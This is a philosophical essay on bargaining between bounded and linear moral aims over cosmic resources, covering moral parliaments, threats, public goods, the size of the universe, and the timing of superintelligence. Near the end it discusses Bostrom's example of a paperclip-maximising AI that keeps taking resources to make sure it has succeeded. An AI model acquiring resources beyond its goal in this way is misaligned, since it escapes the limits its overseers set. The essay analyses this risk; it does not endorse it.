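Now suppose 99 delegates have a linear aim and one wants long lives for the present population. Without a deal, the 99 face a 1 per cent chance that the other delegate's plan wins and leaves the remaining galaxies unused. They would lose far less by giving up the Milky Way than by taking that risk, so they should offer it.

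The compromise depends on the parliament voting on one plan for all the stars. If it voted on each star separately, with no deals between votes, the 99 would take every star, including the Sun. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that separate votes can fail as narrow normalisation does, by producing cycles or a series of choices that is worse than another series by every view's standards. But a single vote on everything a person will ever do would be too complicated to carry out.

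In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) replace the debate with Nash's formula and use credences as exponents. The table above then applies to a single person if we read "power" as "credence". Someone with 1 per cent credence in the smooth bounded preference and 99 per cent in the linear aim would set aside 20,000 galaxies.

But moral views can't go to war or leave a negotiation, so nothing settles what the fallback should be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. One assigns each view its worst outcome among the options that are serious contenders, which produces the zeros in the table. Another is a lottery in which each view's preferred option is chosen with a probability equal to the person's credence in that view. With the lottery as the fallback, the same person would set aside about 2,000 galaxies instead of 20,000.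 The bounded preference would still be 99.9 per cent satisfied. Because it needs so few galaxies, the choice of fallback matters much less than it would between two linear aims.

For two linear aims, the formula with the zero fallback splits the resources in proportion to credence. Many donors feel drawn to do the same when they can't decide between helping people and helping animals. However, the formula rates a weighted coin toss for the whole sum just as highly, and the same donors would probably dislike that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one version of the standard method, which adds up how strongly each view favours an option, weighted by credence. In the published version of their paper, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they conclude more mildly that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

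One objection to bargaining is that its answer can depend on whether choices are considered separately or together. In one example, Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing extinction. If she takes the questions one at a time, the bargaining formula has her toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she lets the two die and gives to preventing extinction, because common-sense morality gives more weight to the first question and utilitarianism to the second. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should consider whatever plans they can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so on their view she should consider them together.

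Their own theory starts from proportional shares, so someone with 30 per cent credence in a view gives its representative 30 per cent of their resources. The representatives change this division only by deals that help them both. For example, if one representative wants to fund fertility treatment and another wants to fund contraception, spending half the money on each achieves nothing by either's standard, so they agree to buy malaria nets instead.

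Proportional shares do badly with galaxies, though they seem reasonable for charity. With equal credence in the two aims, the bounded representative starts with ten billion galaxies. If it has the smooth function with *c* at two galaxies, it will keep them all, because each one still adds a little satisfaction and the linear representative has no other goods to offer in exchange. The linear aim loses half the universe so that the bounded preference can be very slightly more than 99.999 per cent satisfied. If the bounded representative has the step function, it is indifferent to almost all of its galaxies. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which common-sense morality is indifferent between George giving his savings to charity and buying his dream car, and conclude that either is appropriate. By that reasoning, leaving ten billion galaxies unused would be appropriate.

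Including more choices in the same decision, as Jenny does, would help. If the same person is also deciding how to spend money this century, the linear representative can offer its half of that money for medicine in exchange for galaxies.

### Early and late bargains

In practice, people with modest wants often have immodest ones too. Suppose someone's value is min(*x*/*c*, 1) + 0.01*y*, where the first term is the value of a long and healthy life, which takes resources *c*, and *y* is the share of the universe they own beyond that. Owning all 20 billion galaxies would add only a hundredth as much value as the long life. If they bargain with a total utilitarian before they have the long life, they get only *c*, because asking for more would lower the product of the two sides' gains. If they already have the long life, only the rest of the universe is left to divide, and the product is 0.01*y*(1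 − *y*), which is highest when *y* is one half. They then get ten billion galaxies, and would get the same number if the weight of 0.01 were a million times smaller.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue more generally that Nash bargaining now might give such people most of what they want using few resources, but once they are rich their remaining wants are linear and much harder to satisfy. Billionaires' giving is some evidence that wealth doesn't exhaust self-interested wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. People may also be more willing to accept a fair procedure if bargaining happens early, because nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection, and so whom the procedure would favour.

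These are good reasons for a total utilitarian to bargain soon, but weaker ones for everyone else. A diver with an empty tank would also sign away a great deal for air, and we would not normally hold them to that agreement. An early bargain looks fairer if the linear party gives the present population a generous reserve, which it can easily spare, than if it gives the least that desperate people would accept.

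### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Bob would prefer that Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

A threat can change the fallback without changing the division much. Suppose the linear party threatens the present population with a fate as bad for them as complete satisfaction would be good. In the example with equal power and the smooth function, the bounded party's share falls from 200,000 galaxies to about 140,000, but it is still more than 99.998 per cent satisfied. With the step function, it still gets *c*. These results assume that the two sides always reach a deal. The worse danger is that someone carries out a threat, perhaps to make later threats credible.

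How much damage carried-out threats do depends on how heavily bads count. If people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats, and bads weigh the same as goods, the value of the future falls by only 2 percentage points. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried a threat out. Existing laws against blackmail and duress don't rule out every threat of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that did, or that it would be stable.

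The problem can also arise in a milder form, without an open threat. Ord points out that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay them to stop. Similarly, a group that had always intended to spare Earth might announce plans to dismantle it. Each side therefore has to believe that the other would not have done its part without the bargain, which Ord calls "counterfactual trust". Contracts can't provide this trust, because no court can check what someone would have done.

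### Who keeps the bargain

Each side also has to trust the other to do what it promised. Ord suggests the usual remedies, such as inspections, penalties and deals that either side can end if the other cheats. Deals of this last kind work only while both sides still have something to gain from each other. Once a linear party has settled every other galaxy, the Milky Way may be the only thing the present population has that the linear party still wants.

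Only the linear party is tempted to break the bargain, because it can always use another galaxy, while a bounded party with the step function gains nothing by seizing a second one. Ord notes that, without enforcement or a reputation to protect, keeping such a bargain would be wrong under most forms of consequentialism. Someone who thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself makes a better partner, even if they want the same galaxies.

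A deposit could help deter the linear party from breaking the deal. If breaking it would gain that party one galaxy but carry a 1 per cent chance of losing the deposit, a deposit of slightly more than 100 galaxies, about five billionths of the total, is enough. It is harder to find someone who can confiscate 100 galaxies from a party that owns nearly all the others. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would solve this problem if the parties sign while they still need each other.

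Concentrated power makes these bargains harder. If one person with a linear aim controls everything, nobody else can offer a bargain or punish a breach. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. But spreading power widely isn't enough if the majority can forbid whatever a minority values.

### Goods that many people value a little

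Many people may want a reserve for the present population, though none of them wants it enough to provide it alone. Suppose a million people own the reachable galaxies, 20,000 each, and each has a different linear aim. Each would also like the present population to keep the Milky Way, but only as much as they would like an extra thousandth of a galaxy for their own aim. None of them would give up a whole galaxy to create the reserve alone. If they all contribute equally, each gives up a millionth of a galaxy and gets something they value a thousand times as much.

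Forethought calls goods like this "moral public goods" and argues that they could determine how most of the universe is used. In its main example, ten billion people share $100 trillion. Each person values basic goods for themselves, simulations of themselves, and a shared good that everyone values, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. They value the shared good five billion times less than the simulations. If they act separately, they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on the shared good. If they can coordinate, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars of spending on the shared good, so they spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on the shared good. A dictator with the same tastes would spend $400 on basics and everything else on simulations.

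Such bargains are difficult because each person would rather let the others pay. In the Milky Way example, slightly more than 1,000 of the million owners could buy the reserve and all come out ahead, so everyone can hope that a different thousand will do it. An "assurance contract", which takes effect only if enough people sign, helps less than one might expect. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on themselves. If 90 per cent have to sign, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001 per cent, each would gain $900 for a payment of $1 if the contract took effect, but the chance of that is 0.001 per cent. A contract that needs everyone's signature fails if one person refuses. People might even alter their minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody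 would ask them to pay.

Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people for goods they vote for, with power spread widely among the voters. The tax for the present population's reserve would be one part in 20 billion. Owners who don't value the reserve would have to pay too, but they would lose very little. The power to tax could also do harm, since voters might agree to fund cruel punishments or to leave huge regions of space empty.

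Shared goods could also be supported without a government. If a vast universe contains many decision-makers who reason alike, one person's choice to contribute to a shared good is evidence that the others will do the same. This idea, called "evidential cooperation in large worlds", would give even a dictator a reason to contribute, and nobody could gain by leaving it to others. The essay's contributors disagree about how strong the effect is. The idea also seems better suited to promoting happiness in general than to benefiting eight billion particular people, whom distant strangers have no special reason to favour. Those strangers might care more about a general practice of sparing whoever is already alive.

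Coordination can also work against a bounded preference. Forethought considers people whose value is min(1, *x*) + *kg*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *g* is total spending on the shared good. If *N* people each give up one unit, *g* rises by *N* units, which are worth *Nk* to each of them. They therefore meet their own needs first if *Nk* is below 1, but would all vote to give up even what they need for themselves if it is above 1. With eight billion people and a *k* of one in a billion, *Nk* is 8, so they would all vote for a tax that left nothing for their own long lives.

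Hardly anyone would vote that way, which suggests that people's concern for shared goods is not linear in this sense. Forethought notes that people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their money to good causes and rarely change that fraction when they learn how much good a dollar can do. Coordination would not make such people more generous, but they could still easily provide the reserve. If the million owners gave 1 per cent of their galaxies to goods they all valued, that would be 200 million galaxies, and the present population would need only one.

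## If the universe might have been larger

People bargaining over galaxies need an estimate of how many there are, and that estimate has changed. Some once thought the universe might support endless computation. The best current guess is that it can support life and deliberate computation for only a finite time, long enough for roughly 10¹²⁰ operations in total. In 2014 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, asked whether this revision should change which of our values guide our decisions.

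### Tom and Eve

Dai imagines two people who think it equally likely that the universe can support 10¹²⁰ operations or at least 3^^^3, which is a power tower of more than seven trillion 3s. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve wants good things for herself soon. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it is vast, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

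Eve's expected gain is $450,000. Tom promises ten times what he might receive and is still delighted, because each dollar that helps the future go well does far more good in a vast universe than in a smaller one.

Dai then applies the example of Tom and Eve to the competing values within one person. In a moral parliament, delegates who care about unused stars would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in vast ones. Our universe turned out to be small by that standard, so the other delegates should now control what this person does. Dai notices that he still seems to care about the unused stars, and asks whether he should stop.

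### One universe 10²⁰ times the size of the other

How much the linear delegates lose depends on who buys their votes. Suppose the small universe has 10²² stars, as ours does, and the large one has 10⁴². Suppose also that the two are equally likely and that the person gives the two aims equal weight. We can use Nash's bargaining formula, with both sides getting nothing if they fail to agree.

The second aim might be for as much of the universe as possible to follow one religion. This preference is bounded, since its holder can't want more than 100 per cent, but it isn't cheap. Its delegates value a tenth of the small universe as much as a tenth of the large one. To the linear delegates, the whole small universe is worth only 10⁻²⁰ of the large one, so they offer all of it, and the formula gives them the large universe in return. If the fallback is instead that each side keeps half of either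 universe, the religious delegates also get a quarter of the large one. Under both fallbacks, the linear delegates get nothing in a small universe like ours.

The result is very different if the second aim is long lives for everyone now alive, and one star is enough:

| Second aim | Its stars in the small universe | Its stars in the large universe |
|---|---|---|
| One religion everywhere | 10²² (all) | 0 |
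| Long lives, step function | 1 | 1 |
| Long lives, smooth function | 7 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10²⁰ |

With the step function, the bounded delegates want only one star in each universe, so the linear delegates can't trade the rest of the small universe for anything and keep it. Dai's conclusion that the bounded aims should control our universe would give the bounded delegates 10²² stars, though they need only one.

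The puzzle reappears with the smooth function. If everyone knew that the universe was small, the formula would give the bounded delegates 10¹¹ stars. If the delegates bargain before anyone knows its size, the bounded ones get 7 per cent of all the stars, or 7 × 10²⁰, because the loss matters little to linear delegates who might be living in the large universe instead. The extra stars make the bounded delegates better off by only one part in a hundred billion. If the large universe were more than about 2 × 10²² times the size of ours, they would get every star here.

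That leaves choices people can't divide and resources that are still scarce. Tom and Eve trade today's dollars, and today a long life for everyone is expensive. Careers are hard to divide. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a student who is torn between reducing extinction risk and helping the poor, and who would probably fail at both jobs by doing each part-time.

Suppose a student must choose between medicine and starship design, and would toss a coin if the delegates for her two aims made no deal. They could agree that she will always choose medicine if the universe is small, and will choose starships with a probability of 90 per cent if it is large. The overall chance that she becomes a doctor rises from 50 to 55 per cent, and the chance that she builds starships in a large universe, where they matter most, rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Both sides gain, and in our universe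 she should study medicine. Plant points out that even this choice is not completely indivisible, because the student could give spare money to the cause she didn't choose as a career.

### Does a deal nobody made bind anyone?

Dai admits that no such deal took place. Either his delegates weren't meeting at the time or they weren't clever enough to think of it. In ordinary life, people aren't bound by deals they would have made but didn't. A homeowner who would have bought fire insurance but didn't can't make a claim if the house burns down, and the insurer can't charge them premiums if it doesn't.

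Updateless reasoning leads to a different answer. An updateless reasoner follows the policy they would have chosen before seeing the evidence, even when doing so now only makes them worse off. Suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin and will pay you $10,000 on heads, but only if he correctly predicts that you would pay him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying now just loses $100, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless reasoner pays. By the same reasoning, the linear delegates should give up the small universe even without a signed agreement.

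Whether it makes sense to honour the deal may depend on whether the large universe exists. If both universes exist and contain people who reason alike, then when people here honour the deal, people there do too, and the linear aim gains a lot in the large universe. If only the small universe exists, the linear aim gives something up and gets nothing in return. *Universes can specialize*, a 2026 essay on cooperation between universes, considers it likely that many universes exist. It suggests that people might keep deals that looked good before they knew their own position, including deals that give them more power in futures where more is at stake for their preferences.

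Dai knew of no specific argument against updateless reasoning in this case. He hesitated because the conclusion is counterintuitive, because the theory may be wrong in general, and because nobody knows what its mathematics implies for human beings. He also became more sceptical of the moral parliament. But forbidding trades between moral views can lead a person to choose one option when another is at least as good according to every view they take seriously.

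One commenter objected that the delegates should agree only to deals that leave them free to respond to later discoveries. Another participant replied that both sides would vote to give up that freedom in a small universe. Eve's delegates want Tom's to have less power in any case, and Tom's would rather have their power where the future is open-ended.

Another objection is that people may be unable to keep the deal. Someone who learns that the universe is vast may not be able to work ten times as hard for its future, because years of sacrifice tend to make people less productive. If Eve's side of a person can't do its part in the large universe, Tom's side has no reason to give anything up in the small one. This is a good objection to deals about effort but a weaker one to deals about money, which is easier to hand over.

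The same commenter doubted that anyone needs an imaginary deal to reach a sensible result, because a philanthropist who has split a budget between the near and distant future can move money towards the near future on learning that the universe is small. That is true, but the philanthropist would still give the distant future whatever 10²² stars seem to justify, which could be most of the budget, whereas under the deal the distant future would get nothing, however much good those stars could do.

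### How far back should the bargaining start?

The deal also depends on which evidence we pretend not to have. If the delegates know logic but no physics, they may think the accessible universe could be infinite. Linear delegates might then give up their share of every finite universe in exchange for a share of the infinite ones, so even a universe a billion times larger than ours would count as small. Delegates who think value grows faster than the number of stars could outbid them for the infinite universes too. Since the result depends on a physical fact, delegates on both sides might want to devote a lot of resources to physics research before anyone takes control.

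Cosmic expansion keeps what we can affect finite even if the universe is infinite, as some commenters on the puzzle thought. Others thought that any chance of infinity makes the expected amount of computation infinite, but counting every tiny chance of infinite value means also counting every tiny chance of infinite loss, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

It is also unclear how willing the linear delegates would be to trade. Dai asks people to imagine an even chance that the universe supports 10¹²⁰ operations or 10^(10^120). He estimates that more than 80 per cent of the part of him that cares about unused stars would consider the larger universe at least 100 times as valuable. One commenter put the figure at 50 or 60 per cent. Another agreed that a larger universe could be worth many times more than ours, but doubted that anyone can care in proportion to a number like 3^^^3. Delegates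 whose concern levels off would want more in return for giving up the small universe.

The same bargain could divide people instead of universes. Before knowing how influential someone will be, the delegates for total welfare would want control of the person in the cases where they become powerful. The delegates for moral rules, who care whether each person lies or steals, would value every case equally. If influence follows a typical skewed distribution, the least influential 75 per cent of people might have only 38 per cent of the total impact. The delegates for moral rules could take control of that 75 per cent, and the delegates for total welfare could take the rest. If each side started with half the control, both would gain, because the first would now control 75 per cent of people and the second 62 per cent of the impact.

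Ordinary people would then keep their promises while their leaders broke any promise that conflicted with the general good. Many people think the powerful need moral rules more than anyone, because their mistakes do the most damage. A defender could include that danger in the delegates' estimates of impact. But the example shows how easily an imaginary bargain can excuse someone from values they still hold.

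### Contracts and later evidence

Dai raised the puzzle again in the discussion of Plant's essay, and the philosopher Harry Lloyd agreed that it was a problem for the most obvious kind of internal bargaining. Lloyd proposed that people should honor the contracts their delegates would have made in the past if they had had today's evidence. Linear delegates who knew that the universe was small would not have traded away their influence in it, because there was no large universe in which to gain influence in return. They therefore keep their influence under Lloyd's proposal, and Dai can still care about the stars.

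*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a longer working paper by Lloyd, gives a numerical example. Someone divides her credence equally between two theories. She has 100 units of a resource to spend now and a 20 per cent chance of receiving 100 more. The theories differ mildly on how to spend the first 100 units and strongly on how to spend the second 100, which can go to two goods, I and J. Each unit spent on J is a loss of 16 under the first theory, and each unit spent on I is a loss of 6 under the second.

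Before she knows whether the second sum will come, the first theory's representative gives up its half of the first sum in return for the other side's promise that 75.21 units of the second sum will go to I. The second sum then arrives. If both representatives had known it would, they would have agreed on only 55.04 units for I. Lloyd thinks she should now spend 55.04 units on I, because otherwise she would be governed by "the dead hand of her past evidence".

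But the first representative has already given up what she agreed to. Her theory's expected value was 0 with no contract and 35.71 with the original contract. If she does this and then follows Lloyd's rule, it is about −33, while the other theory's expected value rises from 100 without a contract to about 143. A representative who foresaw this would never have signed. Lloyd avoids the problem by stipulating that representatives believe their contracts will be enforced, but then the model depends on that belief being false.

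Insurance can't work if people can rewrite the policy after learning whether the house burned down, so Lloyd's rule solves Dai's puzzle by giving up some deals that would have benefited both sides. It still allows trades between choices that a person already knows about. In another of his examples, two future purchases have a combined expected value of 750 under each of two theories without a trade, and 1,100 if each theory determines the purchase that matters more under that theory.

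Lloyd treats changes of moral opinion in the same way. If someone loses confidence in a theory, the promises made to its representative lose force, and she should act as if she had always had her present credences. This answers another worry from the discussion of Dai's puzzle, that a parliament which settles everything in advance can't respond when people learn more about ethics. It also makes the rule easier to accept. Promises to other people bind us after we change our minds because those people relied on them, but nobody is let down when someone drops a promise to a moral theory she no longer believes.

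For the question of size, Lloyd's rule seems better than giving up our whole universe because of a deal that never took place. This is less clear for someone who deliberately made such a deal before seeing the evidence and has already received some of its benefits.

### Looking for a larger universe

A total utilitarian who finds our universe disappointingly small could also look for resources outside it. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai, 2018) considers the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If that is right, universes with far more computing power than ours probably contain many simulations of ours. People in a simulation might get out by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of the simulators. The simulators might also let them out from kindness, or because they want company.

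We might not even need to leave. Some universes might contain machines that can answer questions no ordinary computer can, and a few of those questions might be about what we decide. Our decisions would then affect those universes without anyone simulating us step by step. Dai imagines a superintelligence descended from us using part of our universe to search for such opportunities. His idea differs from Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns descendants in a universe much like ours who simulate their ancestors.

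The possibility of a larger universe also changes the original bargain. Under a linear aim, a one-in-10²⁰ chance of deciding what happens in a universe 10²⁰ times the size of ours is worth as much as everything ours could hold. Delegates who knew this would have asked for far more in exchange for their votes here.

Arguments from tiny chances of enormous rewards are notoriously easy to abuse. In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Dai isn't sure whether his argument has the same fault. He recommends only that civilisation put itself in a position to work out the right answer, which is much safer than acting on the argument now. One commenter noted that even someone who cares mainly about other universes should probably secure the resources of this one first, since those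 resources could later be used for the search.

No experiment would reveal a mistake in this kind of reasoning. People might fail to notice that they can affect larger universes, or misjudge the value of the strange things they find there. Dai therefore wants advanced AI to become better at philosophy as its other abilities improve, so that it can correct its users' philosophical errors instead of merely deferring to them.

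*Universes can specialize* suggests trading with other universes instead of escaping to them. People here would simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants value, then make whatever our universe is best suited to producing, expecting others to do the same for us. When one reader asked how anyone could know that these universes exist, the author declined to argue the point, and told another reader that the whole essay is conditional on such cooperation working out. If it does, small universes might mostly go to people with unusual wishes, such as wanting one whole universe arranged in a particular way.

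## When the price is time, safety or certainty

Giving eight billion people long and healthy lives takes very little matter, since one star could support the present population for billions of years. But it may also require haste, which can be dangerous, to develop medicines before the people who need them die. Or it may require turning down a chance at a far larger future, or using ever more resources to be sure of success.

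### Ten million years for one percentage point

For a total utilitarian, extinction is far worse than delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay we could cause would lose only a tiny fraction of that time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Still, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster loses about 10²⁹ possible lives, or more than ten trillion if only biological humans count.

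Suppose the galaxies stay usable for *T* years and a civilisation reaches them with probability *P*. Waiting *D* years to raise that probability by one percentage point is worthwhile if

(*P* + 0.01)(*T* − *D*) > *PT*

The longest worthwhile delay is therefore 0.01*T*/(*P* + 0.01). If *T* is a billion years, that is 10 million years when success is nearly certain and almost 20 million when *P* is 50 per cent. Bostrom gives "over 10 million years". Cosmic expansion would also put about 30 million galaxies out of reach in 10 million years, but that is only 0.15 per cent of the total. By the same reasoning, a total utilitarian should accept a ten-year delay to reduce the risk by slightly more than one in 100 million.

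Bostrom argued that, on a person-affecting view, it matters that existing people survive, not only that humanity survives and settles the galaxies. If no one now alive could live long enough to benefit from space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. If some of them could, speed matters as well as safety. A total utilitarian should always choose safety when the two conflict, but someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age first.

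### A risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the possibility that superintelligent AI might cure ageing against the risk that it might kill everyone. The paper compares developing such AI to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people either launch such an AI now or never do. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

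This result depends on valuing every year of a 1,400-year life equally. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. Someone aged 30 who expects to live to 73, and has no wish to live past 80, could gain seven years and lose 43, so they should accept a risk of at most 14 per cent. If future years are discounted at 3 per cent a year, even an endless life is worth only 33 years of life today, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 44 per cent.

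Bostrom agrees that the "full cup" stance, his name for the view that a life is full at about seventy, would favour a significantly later launch. He rejects the stance because he suspects that extra years seem unappealing mainly when they bring illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence against a limit at seventy, but we can infer little from it about the value of a person's thousandth year.

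### How long to wait

People could also launch later, once research has made the AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the chance of catastrophe today, and *r* the rate at which research reduces that chance. Launching after *t* years gives an expected

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

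years of life. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, *r* is 0.105 and the rule is to launch once the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. Faster research can lengthen or shorten the wait. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research halves it every year, the best wait is only 3.9 years, because the risk soon falls far enough to launch. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch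 at once, because waiting reduces it so little.

A total utilitarian can use the same rule with a different cost of waiting. This table assumes an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year:

| Aim | Cost of a year's wait | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lives for the present population | 2.5% of people die (Bostrom's assumption) | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Long lives for the present population | 0.8% of people die (today's rate) | 6.2% | 11 years |
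| Linear | 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Linear | One billionth of the stars' useful life | 0.000001% | 160 years |

The second row corrects what seems to be a serious flaw in the model. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, which is lower because most people now alive are far from old. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is.

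The difference changes how long it is best to wait. Launching at a risk of 18.6 per cent would kill 1.5 billion people on average. During ten more years of research, 620 million people would die of other causes at today's death rate, but the risk would fall to 6.5 per cent. Launching would then cause about 480 million expected deaths, for a total of 1.1 billion. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, so 11 years is slightly too long, but it is much closer to the best wait than eight months is.

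In Bostrom's more elaborate models, research speed varies and is highest just after researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is therefore often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Giving extra weight to the interests of people who are old, ill or poor shortens the wait, because they have more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing the work into secrecy or becoming permanent. He doesn't recommend any particular policy.

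### What existing people want

Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people's preferences are nothing like those in the model. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that nobody should launch such a system without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

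In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic pointed out that existing people care about humanity's future, so a person-affecting view is a poor guide to what they want. The critic added that person-affecting reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but it might deserve a place in a moral parliament. He also noted that governments spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or climate change.

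That spending shows that people care less about posterity than about themselves, but not that they are indifferent to extinction. Even a moderate concern for posterity justifies waiting longer for a lower risk. Under Bostrom's assumptions about death rates, someone who thinks that filling the universe with happiness would be exactly as good as long lives for everyone now alive should launch at a risk of about 10 per cent instead of 18.6, and wait nearly seven years instead of eight months.

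People who care only about their own survival may be a danger to everyone else. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) warns that they should accept larger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, for example, a selfish person would never launch an AI with a 98 per cent risk of causing extinction, but would launch one with a 90 per cent risk. A technique that lowered the AI's risk from 98 to 90 per cent could therefore raise the chance of extinction from zero to 90 per cent.

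### A sure utopia or a 0.001 per cent chance of more

Forethought describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star and a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. The choice does not involve time. Someone with a linear aim would take the gamble, which is worth an expected 10¹⁷ stars. Someone who wants only to protect the present population would refuse it, because the utopia keeps all eight billion people alive, while the gamble saves an average of 80,000, even if the near-best future has room for everyone alive today.

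People who value both long lives for everyone now alive and happiness from the stars face a much harder choice here than when they are dividing up stars. If they value those long lives as much as the happiness from *k* stars, reserving one star for the people now alive is worthwhile once *k* reaches 1, but refusing the gamble is worthwhile only if *k* is above about 10¹⁷. The two sides also cannot agree to divide the outcome, because the gamble puts everyone's life at stake.

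Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. They call it "timid" if it permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. In *Summary*, Francis gives an everyday example of each mistake. It would be timid to go without toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party in the hope that your lottery ticket wins tomorrow.

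When the devil offers the dying person a series of swaps, taking every one is reckless and stopping at any point is timid. To avoid both, one has to say that each swap is an improvement but that the last ticket is worse than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who accepted this might pay the devil to return to the first ticket and then start swapping again.

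An agent with a bounded preference and no other aim is as timid as possible. Once the eight billion people are safe, it would refuse all 10²² stars to avoid a one in a billion chance that all of those people die, even though that chance amounts to only eight expected deaths.

In a universe of limited size, people with both aims can avoid the worst of both mistakes. Anyone whose *k* is between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁵ would refuse the 0.001 per cent gamble but accept a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction for an otherwise certain near-best future. This doesn't refute Beckstead and Thomas, whose result concerns unlimited gains. For someone whose *k* is 10²⁰, the 0.001 per cent gamble would become attractive again in a universe with more than 10²⁵ stars. A *k* that high is also hard to defend.

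The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a simpler reply in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He thinks we can sometimes ignore formal decision theory without being irrational, especially when it leads to paradox. This lets people refuse the gamble without adopting a bounded view. But they still have to decide when to stop trusting the theory, and one in 100,000 is not an absurdly small chance, since doctors and patients regularly weigh risks of that size.

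### Making sure

An agent with a modest goal can keep using resources to become more certain of success. Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* is an AI that wants to make at least a million paperclips. It might have miscounted, so if it cares about nothing else, it has no reason to stop making paperclips or building better equipment to count them.

A person who wants only to keep eight billion people healthy would behave much the same way, even without giving that aim lexical priority, because they would have no other use for cosmic resources.

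We could directly limit the resources the agent uses, or tell it to stop once it reaches a target probability of success. A target alone is unreliable. Bostrom points out that an AI that needs only a 95 per cent chance of success might still choose a plan that uses everything, since that plan would also reach the target.

Suppose the agent does look for the smallest plan that works. A spending limit then fixes how many stars it uses and leaves the risk uncertain, while a target does the reverse. The table compares a limit of 10,000 stars with a target risk of one in a million:

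| Risk to the eight billion with *x* stars | Risk under the spending limit | Stars used under the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/*x* | One in a million | 10,000 |
| 1/*x* | One in 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01/*x* + 0.00001 | 11 in a million | All 10²², without reaching the target |

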